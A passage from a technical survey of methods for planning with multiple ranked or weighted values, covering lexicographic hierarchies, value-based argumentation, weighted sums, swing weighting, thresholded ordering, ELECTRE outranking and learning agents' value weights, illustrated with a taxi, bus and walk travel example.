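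With $\mu = 3$, the goals come last and the robot asks. Grandi and colleagues suggest $\mu = 2$ for urgent deliveries, which puts the goals above the value about annoyance, so the robot sounds the horn unless it is near the operating theatre. They advise against $\mu = 1$ for this robot because it would put the goals above safety.

Comparing two given plans is computationally easy, because the time it takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The planner can also explain the result by naming the value or values that decided it. Finding out whether a better plan exists is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that this problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means that it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Ordinary STRIPS planning is also PSPACE-complete, so ranked values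 do not move the problem into a harder class, but a robot may often have to act on a plan without knowing whether it is the best.

### One hierarchy for several agents

*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) extends the model to several agents who act at the same time and have the same value base. This makes it the clearest formal example of a universal value hierarchy. The shared value base is a simplification that the researchers intend to drop, and they do not argue that agents ought to share one.

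In their example, a childcare robot called Rob shares out toys between two children, Adam and Beth. There are three values, in this order:

1. Subsistence: each child ends up with at least one toy.
2. Property: nobody takes a toy from anybody else, although they may give away their own.
3. Equality: both children end up with the same number of toys.

Subsistence and equality concern the final state, while property forbids a type of action throughout, so one ranking can combine values about outcomes with rules of conduct. If Rob has two toys, it satisfies every value by giving one to each child. If it has only one, no plan satisfies every value, and the best plan is to give the toy to one child. This respects property and achieves subsistence for that child but sacrifices equality. If subsistence and equality swap places in the ranking, the best plan is for Rob to keep the toy, so that both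 children have none.

These are *joint plans*, which a central planner can work out for all the agents. An agent that plans alone does not know what the others will do, so each of its plans could have many outcomes. An *optimistic* agent judges a plan by its best possible outcome, and a *pessimistic* agent judges it by its worst.

When Rob holds all the toys at the start, pessimism doesn't help it choose a plan, because every plan has the same worst case. Adam could block each of Rob's moves while Beth moves the toys to violate as many values as possible. Optimism works better here, because a plan in which Rob takes a toy from a child violates property even in the best case.

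Optimism fails in another example, where several agents share a bin that any of them could empty. For each agent, the best outcome of doing nothing is that another agent empties the bin, which is as good as the best outcome of emptying it. All the agents may therefore do nothing and leave the bin full, even though they agree completely about values.

Grandi, Lorini and Parker address such cases with *anticipated blameworthiness*, which has two forms. An agent is passively blameworthy for a violation if the others might act so that the agent's plan leads to the violation and a different plan would have prevented it. It is actively blameworthy if the value was achievable but the agent's plan guarantees its violation, whatever the others do. An agent that leaves the bin alone is passively but not actively blameworthy, since somebody else could still empty it. An agent that empties the bin earns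 praise in both corresponding senses, so an agent that cares about responsibility has a reason to do it.

Both definitions apply to one value at a time, and the paper does not use them to rank plans. If one plan would make the agent blameworthy for annoying people and another for endangering them, the definitions do not determine which plan is better unless the designer adds a rule for combining blame with the priority levels.

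Comparing two individual plans optimistically or pessimistically is PSPACE-complete, and so is testing for either form of blame. An agent acting alone can compare two plans quickly because each has only one outcome. When other agents also act, it may have to consider every combination of their actions, and comparing two plans becomes as hard as searching for the best one.

Agents that share a universal hierarchy can still act differently. For example, an optimist and a pessimist with the same value base can choose different plans, because their attitudes to uncertainty are not part of their value profiles.

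### A ranking for each agent

The definitions also work if each agent $a$ has its own value base $\overline{\Omega}_a$. The planner then ranks the joint plans once for each agent. When there is one toy, an agent that puts subsistence first wants Rob to give it away, while one that puts equality first wants Rob to keep it. There may then be no single best joint plan, and the model has no rule for choosing between the agents' preferred plans.

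Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, extends Phan Minh Dung's argumentation framework, which consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Bench-Capon attaches a value to each argument and calls a ranking of the values an *audience*. An argument defeats one it attacks unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher, so the same attack can succeed with one audience and fail with another.

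For example, a diabetic called Hal loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, while she is out, and uses some of hers. There are four arguments, each resting on the value in brackets:

- A: Hal was justified, because he was saving his life (life).
- B: It is wrong to infringe other people's property rights (property). This attacks A.
- C: Hal does not infringe Carla's rights if he compensates her (property). This attacks B.
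- D: Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay, so Hal need not compensate her (life). This attacks C.

If an audience ranks life above property, D defeats C, so Hal owes Carla nothing. B survives but cannot defeat A. If the audience ranks property above life, D's attack fails and C defeats B, so Hal must pay. Both audiences accept A. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it and *subjectively acceptable* if only some do. People with opposite rankings can therefore agree that Hal was right to take the insulin and disagree only about whether he must pay for it.

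Bench-Capon treats facts as resting on a special value that every audience must rank first. If Carla has plenty of insulin, nobody can dismiss this fact by saying they care more about life.

*Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) includes an example that closely resembles the choice between the taxi and the walk. Trevor and Katie have to travel from Liverpool to a conference in Paris. They agree that the plane is faster and the train more comfortable, but Trevor puts speed first and flies, while Katie puts comfort first and takes the train, and neither is mistaken. The example then adds a third value, avoiding the boredom of travelling alone, so each traveller has to consider what the other will do.

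Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021), in *Value-based Argumentation*, describe the formal model behind such arguments, the *action-based alternating transition system with values* (AATS+V). It consists of states, agents and joint actions, in which every agent does one thing and the system moves to a new state. If $Q$ is the set of states and $V$ the set of values, the function

$$\delta : Q \times Q \times V \rightarrow \{+, -, =\}$$

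specifies whether a step from one state to another promotes a value, demotes it or leaves it unaffected. A step that promotes a value supplies an argument for taking part in the joint action. Seventeen critical questions supply the possible attacks, for instance that another action would promote the same value or that the other agents may not cooperate.

The journey from Liverpool to Paris does not quite fit this definition. $\delta$ depends only on the initial and final states, which are the same for the train and the plane, so it must give both journeys the same labels. A designer can solve this by making $\delta$ depend on the joint action as well, or by recording the means of transport in the final state.

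Atkinson and Bench-Capon also apply the model to a government that wants to reduce road deaths. It can install speed cameras, educate drivers or do nothing. The values are life, compliance with speed limits, freedom (which cameras reduce) and the budget (which education strains). Suppose drivers slow down as the government hopes and this saves lives. If the government ranks the values in the order budget, life, freedom, compliance, it installs cameras. If it ranks freedom above life, with the rest of the order unchanged, it does nothing.

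They also report that the order freedom, budget, life, compliance leads to education, but their definitions give a different result. The objection to education rests on the budget, which this order places above life and compliance, so the objection defeats both arguments for education. The order freedom, life, budget, compliance does lead to education. Under the definitions, the government does nothing only if freedom and the budget both rank above life and compliance. This holds for 4 of the 24 possible orders, so governments with different priorities can adopt the same policy.

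Evaluating the arguments for one known ranking is quick, as long as no cycle of attacks involves only a single value. Checking whether an argument is acceptable to every possible audience is much harder. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Ten values, the number on Schwartz's list, have 3,628,800 strict rankings, but a planner that knows its user's ranking only has to consider that one.

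Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, apply individual agents' value rankings to whole plans. They use a modal logic with formulas for what holds after a given action to check which plans reach the goal and which values each plan promotes or demotes along the way. Each promoted value gives an argument for the plan, and each demoted value gives an argument against it. The agent's ranking then determines which arguments succeed. In their example, a robot has three ways of getting to a pharmacy to buy medicine for its user.

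| Plan | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through the neighbour's garden | nothing | privacy |
| Take the normal path and cross the road away from the crosswalk | privacy | safety |
| Take the normal path, use the crosswalk and step through water | privacy, safety | good condition |

The robot ranks safety first, then its own good condition, then privacy. It takes the third plan and gets wet because the argument from safety outranks the argument from its condition. Luo and colleagues prove that the most important value at stake always prevails in this way.

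A different ranking can leave the robot without a plan. If good condition comes first, then safety, then privacy, the water rules out the third plan and the danger on the road rules out the second. The garden route would harm only privacy, the least important value, so lexicographic comparison would choose it. But the method by Luo and colleagues needs an argument in favour of a plan, and the garden route promotes no value, since reaching the pharmacy does not count as one. The robot therefore stays at home without the medicine, although a designer could prevent this by including the errand among the values.

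### Small gains and large losses

The main weakness of lexicographic comparison is that the smallest gain on a higher value outweighs any loss on the values below it. Suppose our traveller could also hire a limousine, which scores 9.1 for comfort and 0 for thrift, while the taxi scores 9 and 1. Anyone who puts comfort first must prefer the limousine, even if it costs a month's wages. Thrift affects the choice only when options tie on comfort, which is rare on a fine scale.

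Yes-or-no values avoid this result. If the top value is "comfort of at least 8", the taxi and the limousine both satisfy it, and the taxi then wins on thrift. But a ride that scores 7.9 counts as no better than one that scores 1. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their model is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees.

A designer can soften this by dividing a value into several levels. Suppose the value base ranks three requirements in this order: comfort of at least 3, thrift of at least 3, and comfort of at least 8. The walk fails the first requirement and the taxi fails the second, so the traveller takes the bus, which they could not have chosen by ranking the two undivided values. The value base is then a list of thresholds with an order for giving them up, so the traveller can still choose when no plan meets them all. With thresholds of 5 for both values,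 the plain filter rejects every plan, but a traveller who ranks the comfort threshold first still takes the taxi.

Some values arguably should outweigh all lesser values combined. Grandi, Lorini and Parker rejected numerical weights because they did not want a large number of lesser values, such as politeness, to override safety. For a fixed list of yes-or-no values, weights can protect safety as well as a ranking does. If safety has a weight of 10 and nine rules of politeness have a weight of 1 each, the nine together cannot outweigh it. But two more rules would bring their total to 11, and the designer would have to adjust the weights, which would not be necessary with a ranking.

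This is a good reason to rank safety above politeness, but it does not apply to comfort and thrift, which most travellers would trade against each other. Even for safety, the reasoning holds only when outcomes are certain, as they are in both planning models. If every delivery carries a tiny risk of an accident, a robot that puts minimizing risk first will never deliver any blood.

A designer can also give only a few values strict priority and let each individual rank the rest. The hospital robot always puts safety first, but the priority of its goals varies with the delivery. Bench-Capon's audiences must all accept the facts but may rank everything else differently. A travel planner could rule out unsafe routes for everyone and let each traveller choose between comfort and thrift.

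## Weights and multi-objective decision methods

A traveller who ranks comfort above thrift cannot accept slightly less comfort in return for a large saving. Weights make such trades possible. In a *weighted sum*, the total of a plan's weighted scores, a gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, write it as

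$$V_{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V} = w_1 V_1 + \dots + w_n V_n$$

Here $\mathbf{V}$ lists the plan's scores on the $n$ values, and $\mathbf{w}$ lists the agent's weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Each weight is how much one unit of score on its value adds to the total. A *scalarisation* is any rule that turns several scores into one number. The weighted sum is the most common one, mainly because it works with standard planning algorithms.

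### A plan that no weights choose

Let $w$ be a traveller's weight for comfort, which leaves $1-w$ for thrift. The three ways across town then have these totals:

- taxi: $9w + (1-w) = 1 + 8w$
- bus: $4w + 4(1-w) = 4$
- walk: $w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 8w$

The totals for the taxi and the walk always add up to 10, so the better of the two is at least 5. The bus always gets 4, so no choice of weights gives it the highest total, even though it is Pareto-optimal.

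A graph with comfort on one axis and thrift on the other shows why. The midpoint of the line between the taxi and the walk is (5, 5), which is better than the bus on both values. A weighted sum never chooses a plan that lies below such a line. If the bus scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line and win for any comfort weight between 0.375 and 0.625.

Some reasonable travellers want the bus. It is the only option for a traveller who insists on at least 3 for both values, and no weights can represent that requirement. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, but a weighted sum may not select it under any weights.

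Other scalarisations can select compromises. The squared shortfall from targets chose the bus earlier, and so does the *Tchebycheff function*, which judges a plan mainly by its largest weighted shortfall:

$$-\max_i w_i\,|p_i - V_i| \;-\; \epsilon \sum_i w_i\,|p_i - V_i|$$

The reference point $p$ is an optimistic set of scores, and $\epsilon$ is a very small positive number used mainly to break ties. With a reference point of (10, 10) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 4.5 for the taxi and the walk but only 3 for the bus, so the function ranks the bus first. Roijers and colleagues report a proof by Perny and Weng that every Pareto-optimal plan is best under this function for some choice of weights.

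Such functions are hard to specify, however. Few travellers, for example, could state their reference point. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, accept that these functions can reach every Pareto-optimal solution but object that users cannot easily write their preferences in this form.

### Choices under chance

So far each plan has had fixed scores. In practice the bus may be late, and the traveller may decide what to do only after waiting for it. A *multi-objective Markov decision process* (MOMDP) models choices of this kind. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define it as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle$:

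- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions;
- $T$ gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that reduces the importance of later rewards;
- $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state;
- $\mathbf{R}$ gives a separate reward for each value at every step.

An ordinary Markov decision process has only one reward per step. In both models, the planner looks for a *policy*, which specifies what to do in each state, because a fixed sequence of actions cannot respond to chance. If $\mathbf{r}_k$ lists the rewards at step $k$, the policy's value is the list of its expected total rewards:

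$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\right]$$

For example, a traveller might wait up to ten minutes for the bus, then take a taxi if it hasn't come. If the bus comes in time on half the days and waiting lowers neither score, this policy averages 6.5 for comfort and 2.5 for thrift (ignoring the discount factor).

A weighted sum fits this model well. Weighting the expected total gives the same number as weighting the reward at every step and then adding up:

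$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \dots\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_2) + \dots\right]$$

A planner that knows the agent's weights can therefore replace the list of rewards with a single reward and use any standard method.

Hayes and colleagues nevertheless advise against merging the values at the outset. An engineer who builds a single reward has to guess how the people affected would trade one value against another, and Hayes and colleagues do not think engineers should make that decision. They add that a single number explains very little. Suppose a robot destroys a vase and the owner asks why it didn't swerve. With one merged reward, the robot can report only that swerving would have lowered the expected value by 3.451. If it keeps its values separate, it can report that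 swerving would have saved the vase but raised the probability of bumping into the dog by 0.5 per cent.

The owner can then find the source of the disagreement. If the robot has overestimated the risk to the dog, its prediction is wrong. If the owner would accept that risk to save the vase, the robot's weights do not match the owner's profile.

### Planning once for all possible weights

A planner can do most of its computation before it receives any user's weights, so it doesn't have to make a new plan for every user. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that has to balance commuters' time against pollution. The operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily, and recomputing the whole plan every day may take too long. Instead, the planner computes in advance a set of policies that includes a best one for any price, and each day it only has to pick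 from the set.

A set of this kind is a *coverage set*. For weighted sums, the definition involves two related sets:

- The *convex hull* contains every policy that has the highest total for at least one choice of weights.
- A *convex coverage set* is a part of the convex hull that still contains at least one best policy for every choice of weights.

In the travel example, the taxi is best when the weight for comfort is above 0.5, and the walk is best when it is below. At exactly 0.5, the two tie with each other and with any policy that chooses between them at random. The convex hull contains all of these random policies, but the taxi and the walk are enough for a convex coverage set. A travel app could compute those two policies once, then choose one for each of a million users by checking whether the user's comfort weight is above or below 0.5.

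Computing a coverage set takes more work than computing one policy for a universal weighting. But the planner does this work only once, and in a model with finitely many states and actions, a finite set covers the infinitely many possible weights. The number of users therefore has little effect on the amount of computation needed for planning. Hayes and colleagues add that the same set serves a user whose preferences change, such as a commuter who usually saves money but has an important meeting today.

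Some users cannot state their weights. Roijers and colleagues suggest showing them the policies in the coverage set, because people find it easier to choose between real alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs. But an app that showed only the convex coverage set would leave out the bus, which some travellers want. It would need a *Pareto coverage set*, which keeps one policy for every Pareto-optimal combination of scores and can be much larger.

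The bus becomes unnecessary if the traveller accepts a random choice and cares only about averages. Tossing a coin between the taxi and the walk averages 5 for comfort and 5 for thrift, which beats the bus's 4 for each. Alternating between them on successive days gives the same averages without chance. Roijers and colleagues report that, in general, mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set can match or beat every other policy on average scores. They also point out that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

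A planner can also serve groups of people with similar weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) represents a society by one shared grounding, a set of weightings, and a function that assigns each person to one of them. Each group gets its own policy, which requires fewer policies than one per person but makes the profiles coarser. If a group's shared weight for comfort is 0.55, a member whose own weight is 0.45 gets the taxi but would have preferred to walk. The model also assumes that every profile is a weighted sum, so no group in the travel example would get the bus.

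### What a weight means

At equal weights, the taxi and the walk both get 5. Now suppose the app's designer multiplies every comfort score by ten. The taxi scores 90 for comfort and the walk 10, and the totals become

- taxi: $0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 1 = 45.5$
- walk: $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 9 = 9.5$

The taxi wins easily, although the journeys and the traveller have not changed. To keep the tie, the designer would have to lower the weight for comfort to 1/11 and raise the weight for thrift to 10/11. As with the units of time for the car routes, this happens because a weight is the worth of one *unit* of score. For minerals, the weight is a price per kilo, so a designer would know not to apply it to amounts in tonnes. Comfort has no obvious unit, so a designer needs another way to set its weight.

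The standard remedy in decision analysis is *swing weighting*, which belongs to the tradition of Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. It asks about specific changes instead of importance in general. The steps are:

1. For each value, find the worst and the best score among the options.
2. Imagine an option with the worst score on every value, and ask the person which single value they would most like to raise from worst to best. That improvement, or *swing*, gets 100 points.
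3. Ask how much each of the other swings is worth in comparison.
4. Divide each number by the sum of all the numbers, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Rescale the scores so that the worst score on each value is 0 and the best is 1, and apply the weights to these.

In the travel example, both comfort and thrift range from 1 to 9. Suppose a traveller gives 100 points to the swing in comfort from walking to taking a taxi, and 50 points to the swing in thrift from taking a taxi to walking. The weights are then 2/3 and 1/3. The rescaled comfort and thrift scores are (1, 0) for the taxi, (3/8, 3/8) for the bus and (0, 1) for the walk, so the totals are about 0.67, 0.38 and 0.33. If the designer multiplies the comfort scores by ten, their range becomes 10 to 90, but the rescaled scores and the totals stay the same.

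Swing weights apply only to the score ranges for which they were stated. Suppose a traveller has swing weights of 0.55 for comfort and 0.45 for thrift, and a taxi strike leaves only the walk and the bus. The traveller should walk, because on the original scores the walk gets 4.6 and the bus gets 4. But if the app rescales the scores to the two remaining options and keeps the old weights, the bus gets 0.55 for being best on comfort, the walk gets 0.45 for being best on thrift, and the app wrongly recommends the bus. The weights should have changed to about 0.42 for comfort and 0.58 for thrift, because the comfort swing shrank from 8 points to 3 and the thrift swing from 8 to 5.

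A profile therefore has to record the range along with the weights, and so does a universal weighting. A rule that always gives health half of the total weight implies quite different trade-offs in a choice between two lunches than in a choice between two operations.

### Thresholds combined with an order

Swing weighting gives weights a clear meaning, but there are still no weights that make the bus rank first. Travellers who want the bus need a method that can represent limits.

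*Thresholded lexicographic ordering* combines a ranking of values with a threshold for every value except the last. Let $\tau_i$ be the threshold for value $i$, and let there be $K$ values. The planner first cuts off any score above its threshold:

$$\hat{V}_i = \min(V_i, \tau_i) \ \text{ for } i < K, \qquad \hat{V}_K = V_K$$

The planner then compares the results lexicographically. Any score above a threshold no longer counts, so plans that reach the threshold tie on that value and the planner moves on to the next value.

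Suppose a traveller ranks comfort first, with a threshold of 3, and thrift second. The scores become (3, 1) for the taxi, (3, 4) for the bus and (1, 9) for the walk. The bus ties with the taxi on comfort and wins on thrift. With a threshold of 5, the traveller takes the taxi, the only plan that reaches it. With a threshold of 9.5, no plan reaches it and the taxi wins because it comes closest, whereas the plain threshold filter gives no answer. With a threshold of 3, the method also avoids the odd preference for the limousine over the taxi, because comfort above 3 does not count.

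*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure for selecting actions. At each level, the agent keeps the actions that meet the threshold, or the best available ones if none does. The paper calls this version more controversial than a plain ranking because the choice of threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary". That is a fair concern, but choosing a plain ranking also means choosing thresholds, and rather extreme ones, because a plain ranking is the special case in which the thresholds are too high for any option to exceed.

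A related method uses *slack*, the amount an agent will give up on a higher value compared with the best it could get. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference between a threshold and slack with a journey. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold, while "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is slack. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) uses a version of thresholded ordering for cars and, according to Tercan and Prabhu, replaces fixed thresholds with slack.

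With slack, the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. A traveller who ranks comfort first, with a slack of 5 points, accepts anything within 5 points of the most comfortable option. The taxi scores 9 and the bus 4, so both are acceptable, and the bus wins on thrift. If the taxis are on strike, the bus becomes the most comfortable option. The walk, which scores 1, is then within 5 points of the best and wins on thrift, so the traveller walks even though the bus is still available. With a fixed comfort threshold of 3 instead of slack, the traveller would take the bus in both cases.

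Thresholds are also difficult to use when an agent has to learn step by step. *Q-learning*, a standard method, estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state. Tercan and Prabhu show how its thresholded version fails in a maze where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal square and its second is to avoid bad squares on the way. The only reward for the first priority comes at the goal. If the agent discounts later rewards, only the last step before the goal meets the threshold, so everywhere else the agent pursues only the goal and ignores the bad squares. If it does not discount, every action meets the threshold because the goal is still reachable afterwards, so the agent has no reason to go there.

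Their alternative adjusts the whole policy at once and improves a lower priority only in directions that do not harm the higher ones. In this type of maze, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. In another maze, where avoiding bad squares came first, 7 of 10 runs did. So the method can solve problems on which thresholded Q-learning fails, but it isn't yet reliable even in small mazes.

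*LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises this and an earlier method because engineers have to tune thresholds to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated trials. It proposes a learning method that avoids this tuning. This helps when the thresholds serve only to make training work. But a traveller's minimum level of comfort is part of the profile, so a planner that dropped it would lose information.

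### Constrained optimisation

A planner can also maximise one value and treat minimum levels of the others as constraints. A traveller who maximises thrift but requires at least 3 for comfort takes the bus, and one who requires at least 5 takes the taxi. Thresholded ordering gives the same answers here, but the methods differ when no option meets the minimum. If the traveller requires 9.5 for comfort, constrained optimisation has no solution, while thresholded ordering still selects the taxi.

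Tercan and Prabhu use this connection to break a thresholded ranking down into constrained problems. The planner starts with the most important requirement and adds the others in order until it can't satisfy them all. A traveller who requires 5 for comfort and then 5 for thrift can get the first but not both, so the planner keeps the comfort requirement, maximises thrift and selects the taxi. With $K$ values, this means solving at most about $K$ constrained problems.

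A planner that uses weights can also choose the bus if the profile includes a constraint. If a traveller requires at least 3 for comfort, this rules out the walk, and the planner can apply the weighted sum to the taxi and the bus. It then chooses the bus whenever the weight for comfort is below 0.375. A profile with one threshold and a pair of weights can therefore represent a traveller whom weights alone cannot.

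In a Markov decision process, however, constraints usually apply to averages, so a plan can meet a constraint even when individual outcomes fall short of it. If the traveller wants to maximise thrift while keeping average comfort at 3 or above, the planner can do better than the bus by choosing the taxi with probability 1/4 and walking otherwise. The average comfort is $\tfrac14 \times 9 + \tfrac34 \times 1 = 3$, and the average thrift is 7, compared with 4 for the bus. But the traveller still walks on three days out of four, with a comfort score of 1, so the plan is unsuitable if the traveller meant that no journey should fall below 3.

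### Outranking and vetoes

The methods known as ELECTRE, from the French for "elimination and choice expressing reality", compare plans in pairs and do not compute a total. Figueira, Mousseau and Roy (2016), in *ELECTRE Methods*, trace them to the mid-1960s, when Bernard Roy and his colleagues at the consultancy SEMA proposed the first one, ELECTRE I. It applies two tests. Plan $x$ *outranks* plan $y$ if

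- the values on which $x$ is at least as good as $y$ have a combined weight of at least $s$, the *concordance level*; and
- there is no value on which $y$ beats $x$ by more than that value's *veto threshold*.

A veto threshold limits how much worse a plan may be than its rival, whereas the thresholds used so far set a minimum score.

Suppose comfort and thrift have equal weights and the concordance level is 0.5. Each plan then passes the concordance test against every other plan, because it is better on one of the two values. The veto threshold, which is the same for both values here, determines which plans outrank others.

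| Veto threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 3 | No plan outranks another |
| From 3 to just below 5 | The taxi and the walk each outrank the bus |
| From 5 to just below 8 | The taxi and the walk each outrank the bus, and the bus outranks both |
| 8 or more | Every plan outranks every other |

With a veto threshold of 6, the bus is the only plan that outranks both of the others, since the taxi and the walk are 8 points apart and the veto stops either from outranking the other. Lowering the threshold to 4 makes the bus the only plan that the others outrank, because it scores 5 points below the taxi on comfort, while the taxi scores only 3 points below the bus on thrift. A veto against large losses can therefore favour a compromise or eliminate it, depending on the threshold.

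Outranking may also fail to produce an order. If the weights are 0.6 for comfort and 0.4 for thrift, the concordance level is 0.6 and the veto threshold is 6, the taxi outranks the bus and the bus outranks the walk. But the taxi does not outrank the walk, because their 8-point difference in thrift triggers the veto. The planner then needs another rule or has to leave the choice to the traveller.

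The advantage of ELECTRE methods is that they do not require a common scale for all the values, a feature listed in *An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions*. The first test uses only which plan is better on a value, so multiplying the comfort scores by ten does not change its result. The designer only has to multiply the veto threshold for comfort by ten as well. In ELECTRE, a value's weight is how much it counts in favor of the plan that is better on it, regardless of the margin, whereas the weights in a weighted sum set how much gain on one value makes up for a loss on another.

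The comparison with votes also points to a weakness. Hayes and colleagues object to methods that treat an agent's objectives as separate agents and let them vote on a policy. They argue that the resulting compromise may not be what the user wants, because objectives can interact in ways that a vote cannot represent. Vetoes only partly fix this. They can stop a plan with a very large loss, but below the veto threshold, a loss of one point counts the same as a loss of five.

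### Average and actual outcomes

Suppose a new service gives the traveller an even chance of scoring (8, 0) or (0, 8) on comfort and thrift. The average, (4, 4), meets a threshold of 3 for each value, but neither possible outcome meets both thresholds. The service is therefore acceptable if the thresholds apply to the average, but not if they apply to each outcome.

If $\mathbf{G}$ is the list of total scores on one occasion and $u$ is the function that judges them, the two options are

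$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

The first formula, called *scalarised expected returns* (SER), applies $u$ to the average outcome. The second, called *expected scalarised returns* (ESR), applies $u$ to each actual outcome and averages the results. If $u$ is 1 when both thresholds are met and 0 otherwise, the new service gets 1 under SER and 0 under ESR, while the bus, which gives (4, 4) every time, gets 1 under both.

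The two formulas always agree for a weighted sum. The new service gets 4 whatever the weights, the same as the bus, so a traveller who wants to avoid the gamble cannot express that preference through weights.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible about starting times, early days make up for late ones, so the average matters. If the employer fines anyone who is late, every journey has to be on time. The commuter may value punctuality and money in the same way in both jobs, so a profile has to specify not only values and thresholds but also whether they apply to each occasion or to the long run.

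Judging actual outcomes makes planning harder, because the best next action can depend on what has happened so far. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent's satisfaction equals the lower of its two total scores, and its next action can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it already has (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), which brings it to (7, 7). If it already has (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which brings it to (5, 5) instead of (9, 4). Standard methods choose actions based only on the current state, so the planner has to include the scores so far in the state, which can make the problem much larger.

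Some harms depend on a single moment. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) presents a planning method that first minimises the highest single cost along the way. It then improves the other objectives in order of priority, allowing slightly worse results on higher-priority ones. For a traveller, this would mean making the worst minute of the journey as bearable as possible.

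In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue that one decision can involve several of these timescales at once. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic substances every day for a month. A high dose in one day, a high total over the month and a high average over many months are all harmful. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the workers' skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2 reduce their doses. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month.

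Ignoring random variation, the most skilled worker receives 17.5 a day on the most toxic task. This is below the daily level but adds up to 525 over 30 days. The second worker would receive 28 a day on that task and the third 56, so sharing it lowers the first worker's total but exposes the others to dangerous daily amounts.

Mertens and colleagues trained a separate program for each timescale. The program for single days mostly left the workers on the tasks that suited their skills. The program for actual monthly totals rotated the tasks and kept everyone's total around 400, but sometimes exceeded the daily level. The program for long-run averages rotated the two more skilled workers and let the third take too much. These results show that the timescale can matter as much as the weights, although the experiment was small, with three training runs per method. Each timescale also used a different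 learning algorithm, which may account for some of the differences.

Mertens and colleagues report that no existing method handles all the timescales together, so they built a simple one that multiplies the three measures of safety. This method put the least skilled worker on the most toxic task even more often. They suggest that the program may do well on one or two of the measures and neglect the rest. Another likely cause is that each measure is a sum over the three workers, so better protection for two of them can outweigh serious harm to the third, just as high comfort can outweigh low thrift in a weighted sum. A separate limit for each worker would prevent this, but Mertens and colleagues conclude that not everyone can be safe from long-term exposure in this example. The employer needs more staff or better protective measures, because changing the weights cannot make everyone safe.

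## Simulations that learn each agent's weights

Swing weighting obtains an agent's weights by asking questions. A planner could also infer them from the agent's behaviour, which would help with people who cannot state their priorities. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call this problem *value system learning* and split it into two tasks. A program first learns a single grounding for all agents from judgments about how plans compare on each value. It then infers each agent's weights from that agent's behaviour.

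In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Here the rewards are unknown. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* infers them from comparisons between plans, and *inverse reinforcement learning* from behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the grounding from comparisons and the weights from behaviour.

### Learning the grounding from comparisons

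Behaviour alone would not be enough to learn the grounding. If a driver who cares only about sustainability always takes route *a*, this shows that *a* is more sustainable than *b* and *c*, but not how *b* and *c* compare. A planner needs this comparison because an agent who also cares about other values may have to choose between *b* and *c*.

For each value $v$, experts therefore compare pairs of plans. If $\mathcal{A}_v(\tau)$ is the true score of plan $\tau$ on the value, the answer for $\tau$ against another plan $\tau'$ is

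$$y = \frac{\exp \mathcal{A}_v(\tau)}{\exp \mathcal{A}_v(\tau) + \exp \mathcal{A}_v(\tau')}$$

An answer of 0.5 means the plans are equally good, and a higher answer means $\tau$ is better. The formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which normally gives the probability that somebody prefers one option to another, but here it measures the size of the difference. In the earlier car-route example, the city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and the motorway −2.1, so the answer for the city against the motorway is about 0.57. For sustainability, the scores are −2.0 and −1.2, so the answer is about 0.31.

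A neural network then learns a reward for every step of a plan. It adds up the rewards and puts the totals through the same formula, which gives a prediction $p$ for each comparison. Training reduces the error

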